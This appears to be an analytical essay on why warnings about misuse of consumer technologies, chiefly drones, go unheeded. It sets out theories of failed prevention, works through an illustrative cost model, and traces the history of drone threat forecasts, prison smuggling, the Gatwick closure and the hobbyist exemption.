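# Why correctly anticipated misuse of consumer technologies so often goes unprevented

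## What counts as foreseen misuse, and where it can be stopped

Foreseen misuse of a consumer technology is harmful or criminal use that somebody described in public before it happened. Consumer drones are an example. The Police Executive Research Forum's *Drones* (2020) reports that in February 2019 John Miller, then the New York police department's deputy commissioner for intelligence and counterterrorism, told a conference of police leaders that malicious drones kept him up at night. Local police got the legal power to stop drones only through a law that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, according to the White House's *Protecting America's Airspace* (2025). People also warned that organised criminals would use encrypted phones and that stalkers would use small location trackers. It is hard to explain why such warnings so often fail to prevent the harm, partly because "misuse",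 "warning" and "prevention" each cover several different things.

### Misuse, safeguards and prevention

Misuse is the deliberate use of a product to harm others or break the law, which excludes accidents and malfunctions. Incident counts can include both. Miller counted 82 drone incidents in New York City in 2014, 416 in 2016 and 1,649 in 2018 up to September, a twentyfold rise. But he said most of these involved hobbyists whose drones had fallen out of the sky, sometimes in sensitive places. Two newer figures, from a meeting of police leaders described in PERF's *American police leaders discuss the threat of malicious drones* (2026), don't distinguish pilots who meant harm from those who did not know the rule. The National Football League put drone violations over its games at more than 2,800 a year, and a New York police chief spoke of about 23,000 illicit flights a month over the city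 the previous June and July.

The person harmed is often a third-party victim, someone who neither bought the product nor agreed to its use. Examples include a spectator under a hostile drone and a woman who finds a stranger's tracker in her bag.

A safeguard is a feature or rule meant to make misuse harder, costlier or easier to trace. A retrofit is a safeguard that a maker or government adds after many people already own the product. Retrofits are at a disadvantage because units already sold will lack the safeguard unless the maker can alter them remotely or their owners cooperate. Remote ID, a radio signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and its operator's position, was a retrofit for consumer drones. American officials were still working out its rules in September 2019, when many people already flew drones as a hobby.

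Prevention means stopping misuse from causing harm, whether by discouraging the attempt, blocking it or interrupting it partway. Mitigation means reducing a harm that has already begun, for example by treating the injured or helping a stalked person find and remove a tracker. American drone law uses "mitigation" differently, to mean disrupting, seizing, disabling or destroying a drone (Congressional Research Service, *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions*, 2026). Police who bring down a drone before it reaches a crowd are therefore preventing harm in the ordinary sense, even though the legal term is mitigation.

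### Correct forecasts and useful forecasts

A misuse forecast is a statement, made before the harm occurs, that people will misuse a particular product in a particular way. It counts as correct if it was specific about the product, the actor and the act, and the predicted misuse later happened.

Miller's warning is a good test case because it meets two of these easily and the third only in part. He dated the first use of drones by the terrorist group ISIS to around 2013, so he was reporting what had already happened on foreign battlefields and forecasting only what could happen in American cities. The product was a drone that anyone can buy, the actor was a "lone wolf" who had absorbed terrorist propaganda, and the act was an air attack on a place that barriers and checkpoints protect only on the ground.

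It is not entirely clear whether events have borne this out. In May 2026 PERF's director, Chuck Wexler, still wrote that an attack in the United States was "only a matter of time". The next month the FBI announced that it had disrupted an alleged plot to use explosive-laden drones near a martial arts event at the White House, with at least five arrests, according to sUAS News' *FBI thwarts multi-drone terror plot targeting Trump's White House UFC event* (2026). If the courts establish the facts, the plot will confirm that somebody intended roughly the act Miller described, though the FBI spoke of a network and Miller of lone individuals. It will not confirm the predicted harm, because none occurred. Counting such a case as a failed forecast would be a mistake, because forecasters would then be marked wrong whenever the police stopped an attack they had foreseen. It seems better to record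 it separately, as intent confirmed and harm prevented.

Forecasts about one product can also turn out differently for different kinds of misuse, so "the warnings about drones were right" is too broad a claim to test. In 2020, PERF listed smuggling into prisons and attacks on crowds among the criminal uses of drones. The smuggling forecast is now hard to dispute. The Congressional Research Service notes that, according to the Federal Bureau of Prisons, criminal networks use drones to deliver drugs, weapons and phones to inmates, and these flights are increasing.

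Miller said, "It's not if, it's when," but gave no date. A forecast without a date cannot be proved false, and nobody can say whether it came too early. In June 2026 Rebecca Weiner, the same department's deputy commissioner for counterterrorism, said of weaponised drones, "It wasn't a threat years ago," and added that it was one now (ABC7 New York, *NYPD taking measures to protect NYC from weaponized drones during World Cup*). Miller may have spoken too soon, or Weiner may have been judging the past by the absence of an attack. Miller's forecast is consistent with both.

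A forecast of misuse can be correct and still be useless. "Terrorists may use this" is true of almost any product and gives legislators and manufacturers nothing to act on. A forecast becomes more useful as it specifies more of who will misuse the product, how, when, and what would stop it.

- *Who and how.* The answers tell the recipient which places and people are exposed, and so which organisations ought to be preparing.
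- *When.* A date, or a condition such as a fall in price, lets officials rank the danger against their other business. It also lets others score the forecast later.
- *What would stop it.* A named remedy turns the warning into a request that a particular body can grant or refuse.

A forecast that answers all four questions is actionable, and Miller's came close. He wanted trained officers with equipment to interrupt radio signals "for a limited purpose over a limited area", and legislation to permit it. Police Magazine's *NYPD Wants Authority to Disable Drones Deemed a Threat* (2019) reported that his department was publicly asking for that power in the same month. Only Congress could grant it. So it was clear who needed to act and how, but the forecast had no date, and without one there was no point at which further delay would have become plainly wrong.

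### Four control points and four requirements

There are four control points where someone can stop misuse: the product's design, its sale, its use, and the response by police and victims. Only part of the last belongs to people whose job is preventing crime. In *Citizen participation in crime prevention*, the criminologist Paul Ekblom (2012) observes that most preventive effort comes from ordinary organisations and individuals in their daily routines, while professionals mainly mobilise them or work alongside them. He calls people "preventers" when they make a crime less likely and "promoters" when they make it more likely. Promoters may simply be careless, and one of his examples is a manufacturer who designs and sells a car that is easy to break into. The same manufacturer becomes a preventer when it fits a better lock.

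Ekblom writes in *Designing Products Against Crime* (2014) that preventers must be "present, capable and motivated". For the misuse of products, it helps to divide "capable" into knowledge, legal authority and technical means, since a person may know about a danger without being allowed to act on it, or be allowed to act without having the tools. Together with a motive, these make four requirements at each control point.

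| Control point | Who holds it | Knowledge | Motive | Legal authority | Technical means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Makers and designers, and governments that set standards | How people are likely to misuse the product | Losses of their own, demand from buyers, liability or regulation | A maker may usually change its own product; a government needs a statute | A feature that hinders misuse and spares lawful use |
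| Sale | Makers, shops, online marketplaces, licensing bodies | Who is buying, and for what | Legal duty or reputation, against the loss of a sale | A right to refuse buyers or a duty to check them | Reliable checks and records |
| Use | Owners, managers of places such as stadiums and prisons, firms that run a service the product depends on | That misuse is under way | Protection of their own premises, customers or name | A right to exclude a user or suspend a service | Detection, and a way to restrict the product |
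| Response | Police, courts, victims and those who help them | Who did it and where they are | Usually strong | Powers to search, seize or disable | Equipment, trained staff, usable evidence |

In 2019, New York's police had the knowledge and plainly had the motive, but they lacked the authority. They also lacked the means, because manufacturers would not sell counter-drone equipment to a department that could not lawfully operate it. PERF reports that Congress confined the powers to federal agencies partly because a device that disrupts a drone can also disrupt safety systems on aircraft. Police later gained the authority, but the means lagged behind. The Congressional Research Service found that the FBI's training centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July 2026. *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* (Walsh, 2026) reported that 29 governors asked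 for more places in October.

Someone is in a position to prevent the misuse if knowledge, motive, authority and means are all present at one or more control points. Prevention fails when every control point lacks at least one of these, though different points may lack different ones. The maker may lack a motive, the shop may not know its customers, the stadium may have no equipment and the police may have no authority. Each can then truthfully say that somebody else was better placed to act.

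This simplification is wrong in two ways. First, a requirement can be partly met. Having 61 trained officers is better than having none, but it is far too few for a country. Second, partial safeguards at several points may have some effect together, even though no holder could have stopped the misuse alone.

A full set doesn't guarantee success either if different people hold the pieces. Ekblom and his colleagues helped to develop a clip that fixed under bar tables, so that customers could hang their bags out of a thief's easy reach. The team had studied earlier failures and formally analysed what might go wrong. The top management of a large British bar chain agreed to a trial, and the managers of about 30 London bars were enthusiastic. Even so, contract negotiations were never completed, and the economic crisis of 2008 halted the planned evaluation. The researchers had the knowledge, the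 motive and a design that worked, but they didn't own the bars. Nobody found out whether the clip reduced theft. Ekblom, following an earlier classification by Dennis Rosenbaum, distinguishes between wrong ideas, sound ideas badly carried out, and measures that may have worked but that evaluators could not test. People easily mistake the last of these for evidence that prevention is futile.

When the people directly able to prevent a crime lack what they need to act, outsiders can sometimes supply it. *Super Controllers and Crime Prevention* (Sampson, Eck and Dunham, 2010) uses the term "super controllers" for those who regulate these people's conduct. For instance, a legislature can give them authority, and a court that awards damages can give them a motive.

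Explanations of failed prevention commonly cite institutional, legal and technical factors. In terms of the four requirements, an institutional factor is usually a lack of knowledge or motive in the organisation that holds a control point, a legal factor is a lack of authority, and a technical factor is a lack of means. These categories are useful, but they overlap. New York's lack of equipment looked technical but had a legal cause, which was itself based on a technical worry about aircraft. It is more informative to say who held the control point and what they lacked.

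### The product as tool and the product as target

Much of the research on designing crime out of products concerns theft, which is a different problem from misuse by the buyer. Clarke and Newman's *Introduction* to a 2005 book on the subject distinguishes products that serve as tools for crime, such as guns and spray paint, from products that are its targets, such as cash, cars and jewellery. Ekblom's *Gearing Up Against Crime* (1997) had likewise listed design against misappropriation and damage separately from design against misuse to further crime. One product can be both a target and a tool, such as a phone, which a thief can steal or a drug trafficker can use to organise shipments.

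The difference is mostly in who has a motive to prevent the misuse. When the product is the target, the buyer or the seller bears the loss and has a reason to pay for protection. American mobile phone companies lost more than $800 million in 1995 to "cloning", in which criminals copied a phone's identity to make calls at others' expense. The companies losing the money were also able to stop the fraud, and they virtually eliminated it by changing their own systems. When the product is the tool, the buyer is the offender, and a safeguard would benefit a third-party victim who is not a customer. Lawful buyers may see only the cost and inconvenience.

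Clarke and Newman find that makers have resisted changing their products when the crime did not harm them directly. They resisted especially when they profited from the crime, were rushing out new products, or faced changes that were expensive or of unproven value. Car makers resisted calls for better security for years, although the victims of theft were their own customers. A maker that can disregard its customers' losses has even less reason to act on the losses of strangers. Success against theft is therefore good evidence that design can reduce crime, but much weaker evidence that makers will use design against misuse without outside pressure.

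Evidence on why such gaps persist comes from theory, documentary case histories, court decisions, before-and-after studies of product changes, forecasts checked against outcomes, and the record of AI systems in use. No single kind settles the question. Case histories tend to start from warnings that came true, and courts decide who is liable, not what would have prevented the misuse. Researchers have evaluated relatively few product changes, and AI has been in wide use for only a few years.

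## Theories of why a correct warning does not lead to action

Scholars in several fields have tried to explain why organisations that know of a danger fail to act on it. Most wrote about pollution, burglary or surprise attack, so their theories apply unevenly to the misuse of consumer products. They also disagree about the cause, with some blaming late knowledge of the danger, others a weak motive to act, and others the way institutions handle the warnings they receive.

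### Knowledge that comes too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, published the best-known theory in 1980. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument that while a technology is young and easy to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Control becomes harder through entrenchment, as people and institutions arrange their affairs around the technology and acquire an interest in keeping it as it is. Collingridge therefore preferred technologies with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of correcting a decision that proves mistaken.

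Collingridge's dilemma still applies to foreseen misuse when the forecast is right about the kind of harm but vague about its scale. A person can be sure that smugglers will fly drones over prison walls without knowing whether they will do it ten times a year or ten thousand times. Collingridge's requirement was enough knowledge to justify control, and a legislature might reasonably want to know the number. The dilemma can't explain inaction when decision-makers knew both the kind of harm and its scale.

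There is good evidence that early knowledge isn't enough. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, points out that a new technology often has familiar risks, since the pollutants from a new engine follow the same chemistry as those from an old one. Regulators still usually acted late. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before governments began to control emissions. Advocates of control often lost at first, then won as traffic grew and engineers showed that controls were feasible and affordable. The obstacle in these cases was mainly political. The eventual success also fits poorly with Collingridge's argument, because it came after the technology was entrenched.

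Misuse is harder to predict than exhaust fumes, though, because it depends on what offenders decide to do. The same article lists among the most difficult risks to manage those that depend on how people respond to an innovation.

Collingridge's own examples were nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, which have long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. A consumer drone has almost none of these features, so by his indicators it ought to be easy to correct. It is hard to correct because so many units are in private hands. Nuclear power, which he thought showed the dilemma most strongly, is one of the successes in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, partly because the danger is concentrated in a small number of plants with technically competent operators and several layers of protection, which nobody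 can arrange for a product in millions of homes.

However, misuse can be easy to control late when a company still runs the service that a product depends on. American phone companies ended phone cloning by changing their own systems after customers had bought their handsets. The age of a technology may therefore matter less than whether anyone can still alter the units already sold.

### Products designed without offenders in mind

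The British criminologist Ken Pease argued instead that the knowledge was available early and nobody looked for it. Ekblom's *Future Imperfect* (2001) describes the sequence. Designers create a product without thinking about crime, offenders discover its uses, and a "crime harvest" follows. Makers then try to retrofit security, or users have to put up with inconvenient procedures. In one of Ekblom's examples, a borough introduces wheeled rubbish bins and burglaries rise within weeks, because burglars climb on the bins to get over garden walls and hide stolen goods in them.

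Ekblom argued in 1997 that designers fail to foresee such misuse because they normally design for people who use a product as intended, or who misuse it without malice. They are practised at anticipating innocent mistakes, and build checks against them into electric drills and video recorders. But they lack the offender's point of view, which he calls the ability to "think thief". The result is a "legacy" of crime that can last for years, until owners replace the product. He considers retrofits always less efficient than security designed in from the start, and warns that even security added at the design stage is often an afterthought, constrained by earlier design decisions.

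If designers fail to act because they are ignorant of crime, systematic anticipation should help. Ekblom describes a British government panel that tried to look some 20 years ahead for new crime threats, and an insurers' laboratory that attacked new models of car to find their weaknesses. But ignorance of crime cannot explain why a maker read a public forecast of misuse and changed nothing, because the forecaster had already identified the problem. Ekblom's 1997 paper allows for this by listing the motivation of designers, and of the firms that commission them, as a separate condition "of a wholly different order", but leaves it aside.

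Offenders also adapt. In *Innovation and Crime Prevention*, Ekblom and Pease (2014) describe an arms race between offenders and preventers in which any advantage is temporary. They interpret the fall in crime across the Western world in the 1990s as one such advantage for preventers, gained notably through better vehicle security. A safeguard against the predicted method may therefore not last as long as the product, which complicates the case for acting on a forecast. Ekblom's answer is to keep renewing safeguards, but a maker that wants to save money could use their short life as a reason to wait.

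### Costs that fall on other people

Economists call harm to outsiders, such as third-party victims or the taxpayers who fund the police, an external cost. A firm that ignores external costs can forecast misuse accurately and still find that preventing it is unprofitable.

An example with invented figures shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a product has a 0.2 probability of being misused, and misuse would cost society 50 million. A safeguard costing 3 million would prevent 60% of the harm. Its expected benefit to society is 0.2 × 0.6 × 50 million, or 6 million, twice its cost.

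More generally, society gains from a safeguard when *p* × *s* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of misuse, *H* is the harm, *s* is the fraction of the harm that the safeguard stops, and *C* is the safeguard's cost. The safeguard is therefore justified when the forecast probability of misuse is above *C* / (*s* × *H*), which here is 3 / 30, or 10%.

Now suppose the maker bears only 5% of the harm, through lawsuits, lost sales and damage to its reputation. Its expected benefit is 5% of 6 million, or 0.3 million, but the safeguard still costs 3 million. Its threshold probability is 0.1 / 0.05, or 2. Since no probability can exceed 1, no forecast can make the safeguard worth buying for this firm.

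| Share of the harm that the maker bears | Maker's expected benefit when misuse has a probability of 0.2 | Probability above which the maker gains by acting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 million | 0.1 |
| 50% | 3 million | 0.2 |
| 20% | 1.2 million | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.6 million | 1 |
| 5% | 0.3 million | 2, which is impossible |

Better forecasting can help when the firm bears a moderate share of the harm. At 20%, evidence that raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 would change the firm's decision. At 10% or less, something other than the forecast has to change. A court or legislature can make the firm bear more of the harm, a regulator can require the safeguard, or engineers can make it cheaper. With a share of 5% and a probability of 0.2, the safeguard would have to cost less than 0.3 million for the firm to adopt it voluntarily.

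In this model, the maker cares only about money and can put a figure on the harm. Real firms sometimes act from conscience, or from fear of a scandal whose cost they cannot estimate. The model would describe makers poorly if those who bore little of the harm regularly paid for costly safeguards without outside pressure, but the historical record suggests that they mostly do not. Ekblom revisited the conclusions of Clarke and Newman's 2005 book six years later, in his introduction to a sequel, and amended several of them but not the one about makers' reluctance. He also reported that a brief British interest in a "polluter pays" approach, which held companies responsible for the crime their products caused, had led to significant changes in the design of mobile phone services. This is modest evidence that making companies bear more of the cost of misuse can lead them to change their designs.

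### Warnings that people hear and set aside

Governments are supposed to care about harm to the public, so external costs explain their inaction less well. Research on surprise attacks is useful here because it covers governments that had strong reasons to act.

The classic study is Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962). American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes before the attack of December 1941, but nobody at the centre combined the evidence, which was divided among several agencies. Bureaucracy delayed some of it, and secrecy rules kept some from people who needed it. Other clues pointed towards a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Wohlstetter called clues to the real attack "signals" and the many irrelevant or contradictory clues "noise". She warned that after a disaster people remember the signals and forget the noise, so the warning looks much clearer than it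 did at the time. Anyone who searches old documents for early warnings about drones may overestimate their clarity for the same reason.

Noise in this sense is a smaller problem for a forecast made openly, such as John Miller's to a conference of police leaders. But officials also hear many other warnings, most of them about things that never happen. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who reputedly served from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worriers came to him to predict war. He said he denied it each time and was wrong only twice, which is an excellent record by a simple count, but the two mistakes were the world wars.

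Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable, and that leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He attributed the major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, not to analysts who missed data. Reforms bring new problems, because leaders have little time and a system that warns more readily also raises more false alarms. Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when the attack came. The chief of staff had been wrong in May, and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers. Betts also noted that a successful warning can look like a false one, since an attacker who has lost surprise may call off the attack.

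The economist Thomas Schelling's foreword to Wohlstetter's book (reproduced at length in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018) lists further causes, including an alarm that somebody has disconnected because it went off so often, and dangers that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of". When control points are divided among several parties, each can easily assume that another is dealing with misuse.

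An attack warning, however, concerns one adversary and a short period. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a later study of Pearl Harbor, treats the analyst's problem as a choice between alerting a decision-maker now and waiting to learn more. A misuse forecast usually concerns many possible offenders over many years, so waiting always looks reasonable and there is no particular day by which someone must decide. Schelling observed that people struggle to rise to the occasion until they are sure it is the occasion, and when misuse is gradual, that moment may never come.

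Business scholars have applied similar ideas to companies. *Predictable Surprises* (Bazerman and Watkins, 2008) blames psychological, organisational and political barriers for disasters that leaders should have seen coming. According to West's summary in *Best In Brief*, it recommends recognising a threat, giving it priority and mobilising a response. Bazerman told the Harvard Gazette about his own experience of the gap between these steps in *Seeing what leaders miss* (2014). The American government had hired him as an expert witness against the tobacco industry, and shortly before he testified he felt pressure to weaken his written evidence. The request bothered him, but he was busy and unsure what it meant. He recognised its gravity only six weeks later, when he read that another witness reported the same pressure. He thought such lapses were often "somewhere in the middle" between failing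 to notice and noticing without acting.

This theory is hard to test because it is so broad. Almost any failure has a psychological, organisational or political side, and the theory was developed from disasters that had already happened. It becomes testable if an investigator says in advance which step failed. If officials failed to prioritise the danger, for example, records should show that they discussed it and repeatedly put off acting on it.

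### Who organises, and when politicians listen

Even a government that takes a warning seriously may face organised opposition. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups are hard to organise when each member has only a small stake, because everyone can hope to benefit from other people's efforts. Melnick (1998), in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, applies this to pollution, where millions of people would each gain a little from clean air, while the cost of cleaning it falls on a few companies that are already organised. Potential victims of misuse are even harder to organise, since most don't yet know they will be victims.

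The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by how widely their costs and benefits are spread, most fully in the concluding chapter of *The Politics of Regulation* (Wilson, 1980). A Stanford GSB teaching note, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), lays out the four combinations. If a few people would benefit and a few others would bear the costs, interest groups fight over the policy. If a few would benefit and many would bear the costs, the beneficiaries tend to get their way as clients of government. If both benefits and costs are widely spread, the outcome depends on majority opinion. If many would benefit and a few would bear the costs, a law needs a political entrepreneur to mobilise people who would otherwise stay quiet.

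Many, but not all, safeguards against misuse need an entrepreneur of this kind. Sports leagues, airports and prisons are organised and know they are exposed to drone misuse. Wilson's scheme therefore implies that drones over stadiums should get political attention sooner than trackers used by stalkers, even if stalking does more harm.

Melnick's history of American environmental law is a serious objection to Olson's theory. Congress passed strict laws that benefited dispersed citizens, and environmental groups survived because their members cared about the cause. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader showed that labelling a legislator's vote "anticonsumer" could rouse previously inattentive voters, and after he had done it several times, the threat was often enough. Companies sometimes joined in for profit. American producers of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, endorsed an international agreement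 against the chemicals once they saw they could make windfall profits from it. Melnick judges the older theories more incomplete than wrong. Coalitions for dispersed victims do form, but slowly. Amendments to the Clean Air Act came up in nearly every Congress of the 1980s and passed only in 1990.

Agenda-setting theory concerns when such laws pass. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy changes happen in the brief periods when a problem is recognised, a solution has been worked out and the politics are favourable. Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, the sudden and visible harms that can bring these conditions together. Melnick cites Marver Bernstein, who wrote in 1955 that most regulatory laws come out of brief moments of intense political agitation, after which public attention and political commitment fade. On these accounts, a warning alone should change little.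 It may still shape the response to an attack, because legislators in a hurry will probably adopt a remedy that somebody has already prepared.

A burst of attention can also set prevention back. Ekblom recounts in his introduction to the sequel to Clarke and Newman that the British government ignored warning signs about street crime from its own statisticians. When a public panic followed, mainly over mobile phone theft, ministers paid for a massive increase in police overtime. Some of the money came from an initiative to persuade industry to design against crime, and work on making mobile phones less vulnerable to crime lost funding.

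### When leaving misuse unprevented is right

A maker or legislature can also be right to leave a foreseen misuse alone. The worked example above included only the price of the safeguard. Suppose lawful users also lose time, features or privacy worth 4 million. The total cost is then 7 million for an expected benefit of 6 million, and the threshold probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.23. Since the probability of misuse is only 0.2, doing nothing is the better choice for society, and it was still the right decision if the misuse later happens as forecast.

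In hindsight, a forecast that came true can look like an ignored warning even when the decision not to act was sensible. For example, twenty products might each have a 5% chance of causing 50 million in harm, and a safeguard for each might cost 3 million and bring an expected benefit of 1.5 million. Leaving aside the costs to lawful users, declining all twenty safeguards saves 60 million and gives up 30 million in expected protection. On average, one of the twenty forecasts will still come true.

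Waiting can be sensible too, if a retrofit will work. In the original example, acting early brings a net gain of 3 million. If the maker waits instead, and a retrofit costing 4 million would still stop half of the harm, the expected net gain to society is 0.2 × (25 million − 4 million), or 4.2 million, because the firm pays only if the misuse appears. Waiting is then better, even though the retrofit is more expensive and less effective. But if the retrofit costs 9 million and stops only 30% of the harm, the expected gain from waiting falls to 1.2 million, and acting early is better. Ekblom may well be right that retrofits are always less efficient, but that does not mean makers should always act first.

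It is often hard to prevent misuse without burdening lawful users, because the qualities that serve an owner can also serve an offender. A laptop is meant to be small, portable and easy to use, and all three qualities also suit a thief. Ekblom compares the design problem to finding a cancer drug that kills the tumour and spares the rest of the body. In *Future Imperfect* he adds that false alarms do harm, as does being caught unawares.

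This argument is easy to abuse, however. The maker that would pay for a safeguard often knows the most about its cost and has an interest in overstating it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, following work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, describes a comparable bias in fisheries, where political pressure tends to settle doubt about the sustainable catch in favour of a larger one. Inaction can also turn out well by luck, so a claim that it was justified needs evidence that somebody compared the costs and benefits at the time, preferably using figures that did not all come from the maker.

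### What the case histories can test

The theories differ most clearly over what should change shortly before somebody takes effective action.

| Explanation | What should change shortly before action | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Collingridge's dilemma | Evidence about the scale of the harm becomes firm | Decision-makers knew the scale early, when control was cheap, and did nothing |
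| Crime harvest | Designers learn how offenders use the product | Designers knew of the forecast before launch and ignored it |
| External costs | The maker has to bear more of the harm, or the safeguard becomes cheaper | Makers who bear little harm pay for costly safeguards unprompted |
| Dismissed warnings | Leaders give an old warning more weight | Leaders accepted the warning and gave it priority, but lacked the authority or means to act |
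| Concentrated costs | Victims organise, or find an entrepreneur or a business ally | Unorganised victims quickly win protection that organised makers oppose |
| Focusing events | A sudden, visible harm occurs | Legislators act without one, or ignore several |
| Justified inaction | The expected harm rises, or the cost to lawful users falls | Nobody weighed the costs, or a cheap and harmless safeguard was available throughout |

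A single event can fit several rows. A drone attack on a crowd would provide evidence of scale, expose the maker to lawsuits and get legislators' attention, all at once. If a law followed, researchers could not tell from its timing alone which of these mattered. Comparisons are more informative, for instance between two kinds of misuse of the same product when only one has organised victims, or between makers who faced the same warning but different liability.

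Theory also can't establish the facts on which the answer depends, such as how much of the harm a real maker bore, what officials knew in a given year and whether the proposed safeguard would have worked. The worked example assumes that the maker bears 5% of the harm and that the safeguard is 60% effective. With the other figures unchanged, the safeguard would save the maker more than it cost only if the maker's share rose above 50%, and would cost society more than it saved only if its effectiveness fell below 30%.

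## Consumer drones, from the first warnings to police powers in 2025

American legislators were warned about terrorist drones about a decade before quadcopters, the small four-rotor drones now widely sold, reached a mass market. *Remotely Piloted Innovation* (Rassler, 2016) traces the public discussion to 2002, when Christopher Bolkcom of the Congressional Research Service told a US Senate subcommittee that unmanned aircraft would appeal to terrorists because they were cheap, potentially accurate and likely to get past air defences. By October of that year, Louis Mizell, a former intelligence officer, had listed 43 cases in which 14 terrorist groups had threatened, developed or used some kind of remote-control delivery system.

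### The first forecasts and the sceptics

Miasnikov (2004), writing from a research centre near Moscow, made a more specific forecast in *Threat of Terrorism Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, which came out in English in March 2005. He observed that earlier studies had concentrated on hostile governments, and on converted missiles and light aeroplanes. He examined what terrorists could do with cheaper equipment, and concluded that the threat existed and would grow. Small drones could reach places that a car bomber could not, the preparations were easy to hide, and air defences worked badly against low-flying targets. Looking back in *The Threat of the Use of Small UAVs by Terrorists*, Miasnikov (2011) named model aircraft as the most likely source of danger, since anyone could buy the parts and no authority controlled their assembly or testing. He thought air defence was the wrong answer and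 favoured prevention and public awareness.

His main claim proved correct, but some of the details did not. He was thinking of model aeroplanes, which take some skill to build and fly, and he stressed how far they could travel. Most of the drones that caused trouble were short-range quadcopters that were sold ready to fly and stabilised themselves in the air. He also listed mass killing with chemical or biological weapons among the attractions for terrorists, but no terrorist has done that with a drone. He wrote about terrorism, whereas smuggling became the routine criminal use.

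Miasnikov was surprised to learn later that a government had acted on his forecast. In July 2008 a deputy chief in a regional branch of Russia's interior ministry signed an order that cited the report. According to the order, the ministry had studied the market for imported model aircraft and reached similar conclusions. Officers were to work with model-flying clubs to learn of anyone planning an attack, and to report back in under four weeks. Miasnikov did not know whether the work continued or did any good. The plan relied on hobbyists knowing one another, so it would have become much less useful once shops sold drones to people who belonged to no club.

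Sceptics did not usually say that a drone attack was impossible. Schneier (2006), in *The Ultimate Terrorist Threat*, mocked a news report about such attacks as hype about a "movie-plot threat", then told his readers that the attack was obviously practical. He objected that people fix on vivid scenarios precisely because they could happen. Several readers added that a car bomb would carry far more explosive for far less effort. In 2008 researchers at the RAND Corporation, whose work Rassler summarises, found that drones had no major advantage over other ways of attacking similar targets, and expected terrorists to use them only occasionally, as a "niche threat". According to an analysis published by NTI, an American non-profit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, amateurs would probably find it harder to build a reliable small cruise missile than one enthusiast's project suggested.

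The sceptics were right for a long time. Even in 2016, Rassler rated an attack with a single drone as moderately likely and low to moderate in lethality. But the sceptics' case rested on the skill and effort that a drone attack required, and manufacturers were about to greatly reduce both. A sceptic could have usefully forecast that the danger would rise once novices could buy cheap, stable drones.

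In the meantime, the main missing requirement was a motive to act. Model aircraft makers bore none of the harm, and security services had more urgent threats. Miasnikov himself said in 2011 that it would be a mistake to overplay the danger, and he did not rank it as the top threat. Giving it low priority was defensible in those years, provided somebody was watching for conditions to change.

### Battlefields, prisons and an airport

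In August 2016, the Lebanese group Hezbollah reportedly dropped two small bombs in Syria from a modified commercial drone, which Rassler describes as a first for a terrorist group. By October, Islamic State appeared to be the only terrorist group that had killed anyone with an armed drone, reportedly two Kurdish fighters. That winter, it regularly used shop-bought quadcopters against Iraqi troops in the battle for Mosul.

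Rassler found no plot by an individual inspired by Islamic State to use a drone outside the group's territory in Syria and Iraq. He attributed terrorists' limited success with drones to the short range, short endurance and small payloads of commercial models, to the terrorists' own choices, and to state countermeasures. He expected the drones to improve. He also listed smuggling and the disruption of events among the main ways terrorists could use them, and he recommended that the American government systematically record cases of misuse. Ten years later, the police leaders who met at PERF in May 2026 were still advising one another to track drone incidents in a standard way. So even when the general danger was well known, officials lacked good evidence of its scale, which is the kind of ignorance Collingridge's dilemma describes.

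Prisons had the clearest evidence of harm. In September 2020 the US Justice Department's inspector general reported that federal prisons had recorded 23 drone incidents in 2018 and 57 in 2019, and that the true number was probably higher. One recovered drone was carrying 20 mobile phones, 23 vials of injectable drugs, syringes and tobacco. In England and Wales the prison service recorded 1,712 drone incidents in the year to March 2025, 43% more than the year before.

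Prison managers had a motive to act against drones, but in the United States they at first lacked the authority. Federal prisons obtained it, through the Justice Department, only in October 2018, and the department issued guidance on using it in April 2020. Most American prisoners, however, are in state prisons and local jails, whose staff had no such authority until December 2025, at least five years after the forecast was confirmed.

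Britain's best-known drone incident is harder to classify. Between 19 and 21 December 2018, reported drone sightings repeatedly closed the runway at Gatwick, the country's second-busiest airport. Airlines cancelled or diverted about 1,000 flights, affecting some 140,000 passengers. Sussex Police considered many of the witnesses credible, but nobody has produced a verified photograph of a drone. The police ended their investigation in 2019 without charging anyone. They had arrested a local couple who turned out to be innocent, and later paid them £200,000.

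A Remote Control project report (2015), which Rassler dates to January 2016, surveyed how hostile drones might be used against British targets. Its lead author, Chris Abbott, urged the government to adopt countermeasures that would still allow legitimate flying, Counter Terror Business reported. One proposal was for directional jammers that police could use in cities. Flying a drone at Gatwick was already illegal, since Britain had banned drone flights within a kilometre of an airport that July, but the airport lacked the technical means to tell whether a reported drone was there. Closing the runway was therefore the cautious response to each new sighting, so even false reports could have kept the airport shut.

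The Gatwick incident is therefore stronger evidence for a forecast of costly disruption than for a forecast of deliberate misuse, because it is uncertain whether a drone was there and, if one was, what its pilot intended.

### An exemption for hobbyists

Just before consumer drones became popular, the US Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from making any rule about model aircraft flown purely for recreation. The exemption, Section 336 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, covered aircraft under 55 pounds whose owners followed a national hobby organisation's safety guidelines, among other conditions. The FAA could still take action against anyone who endangered other aircraft. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, which represents model flyers, had lobbied for the exemption.

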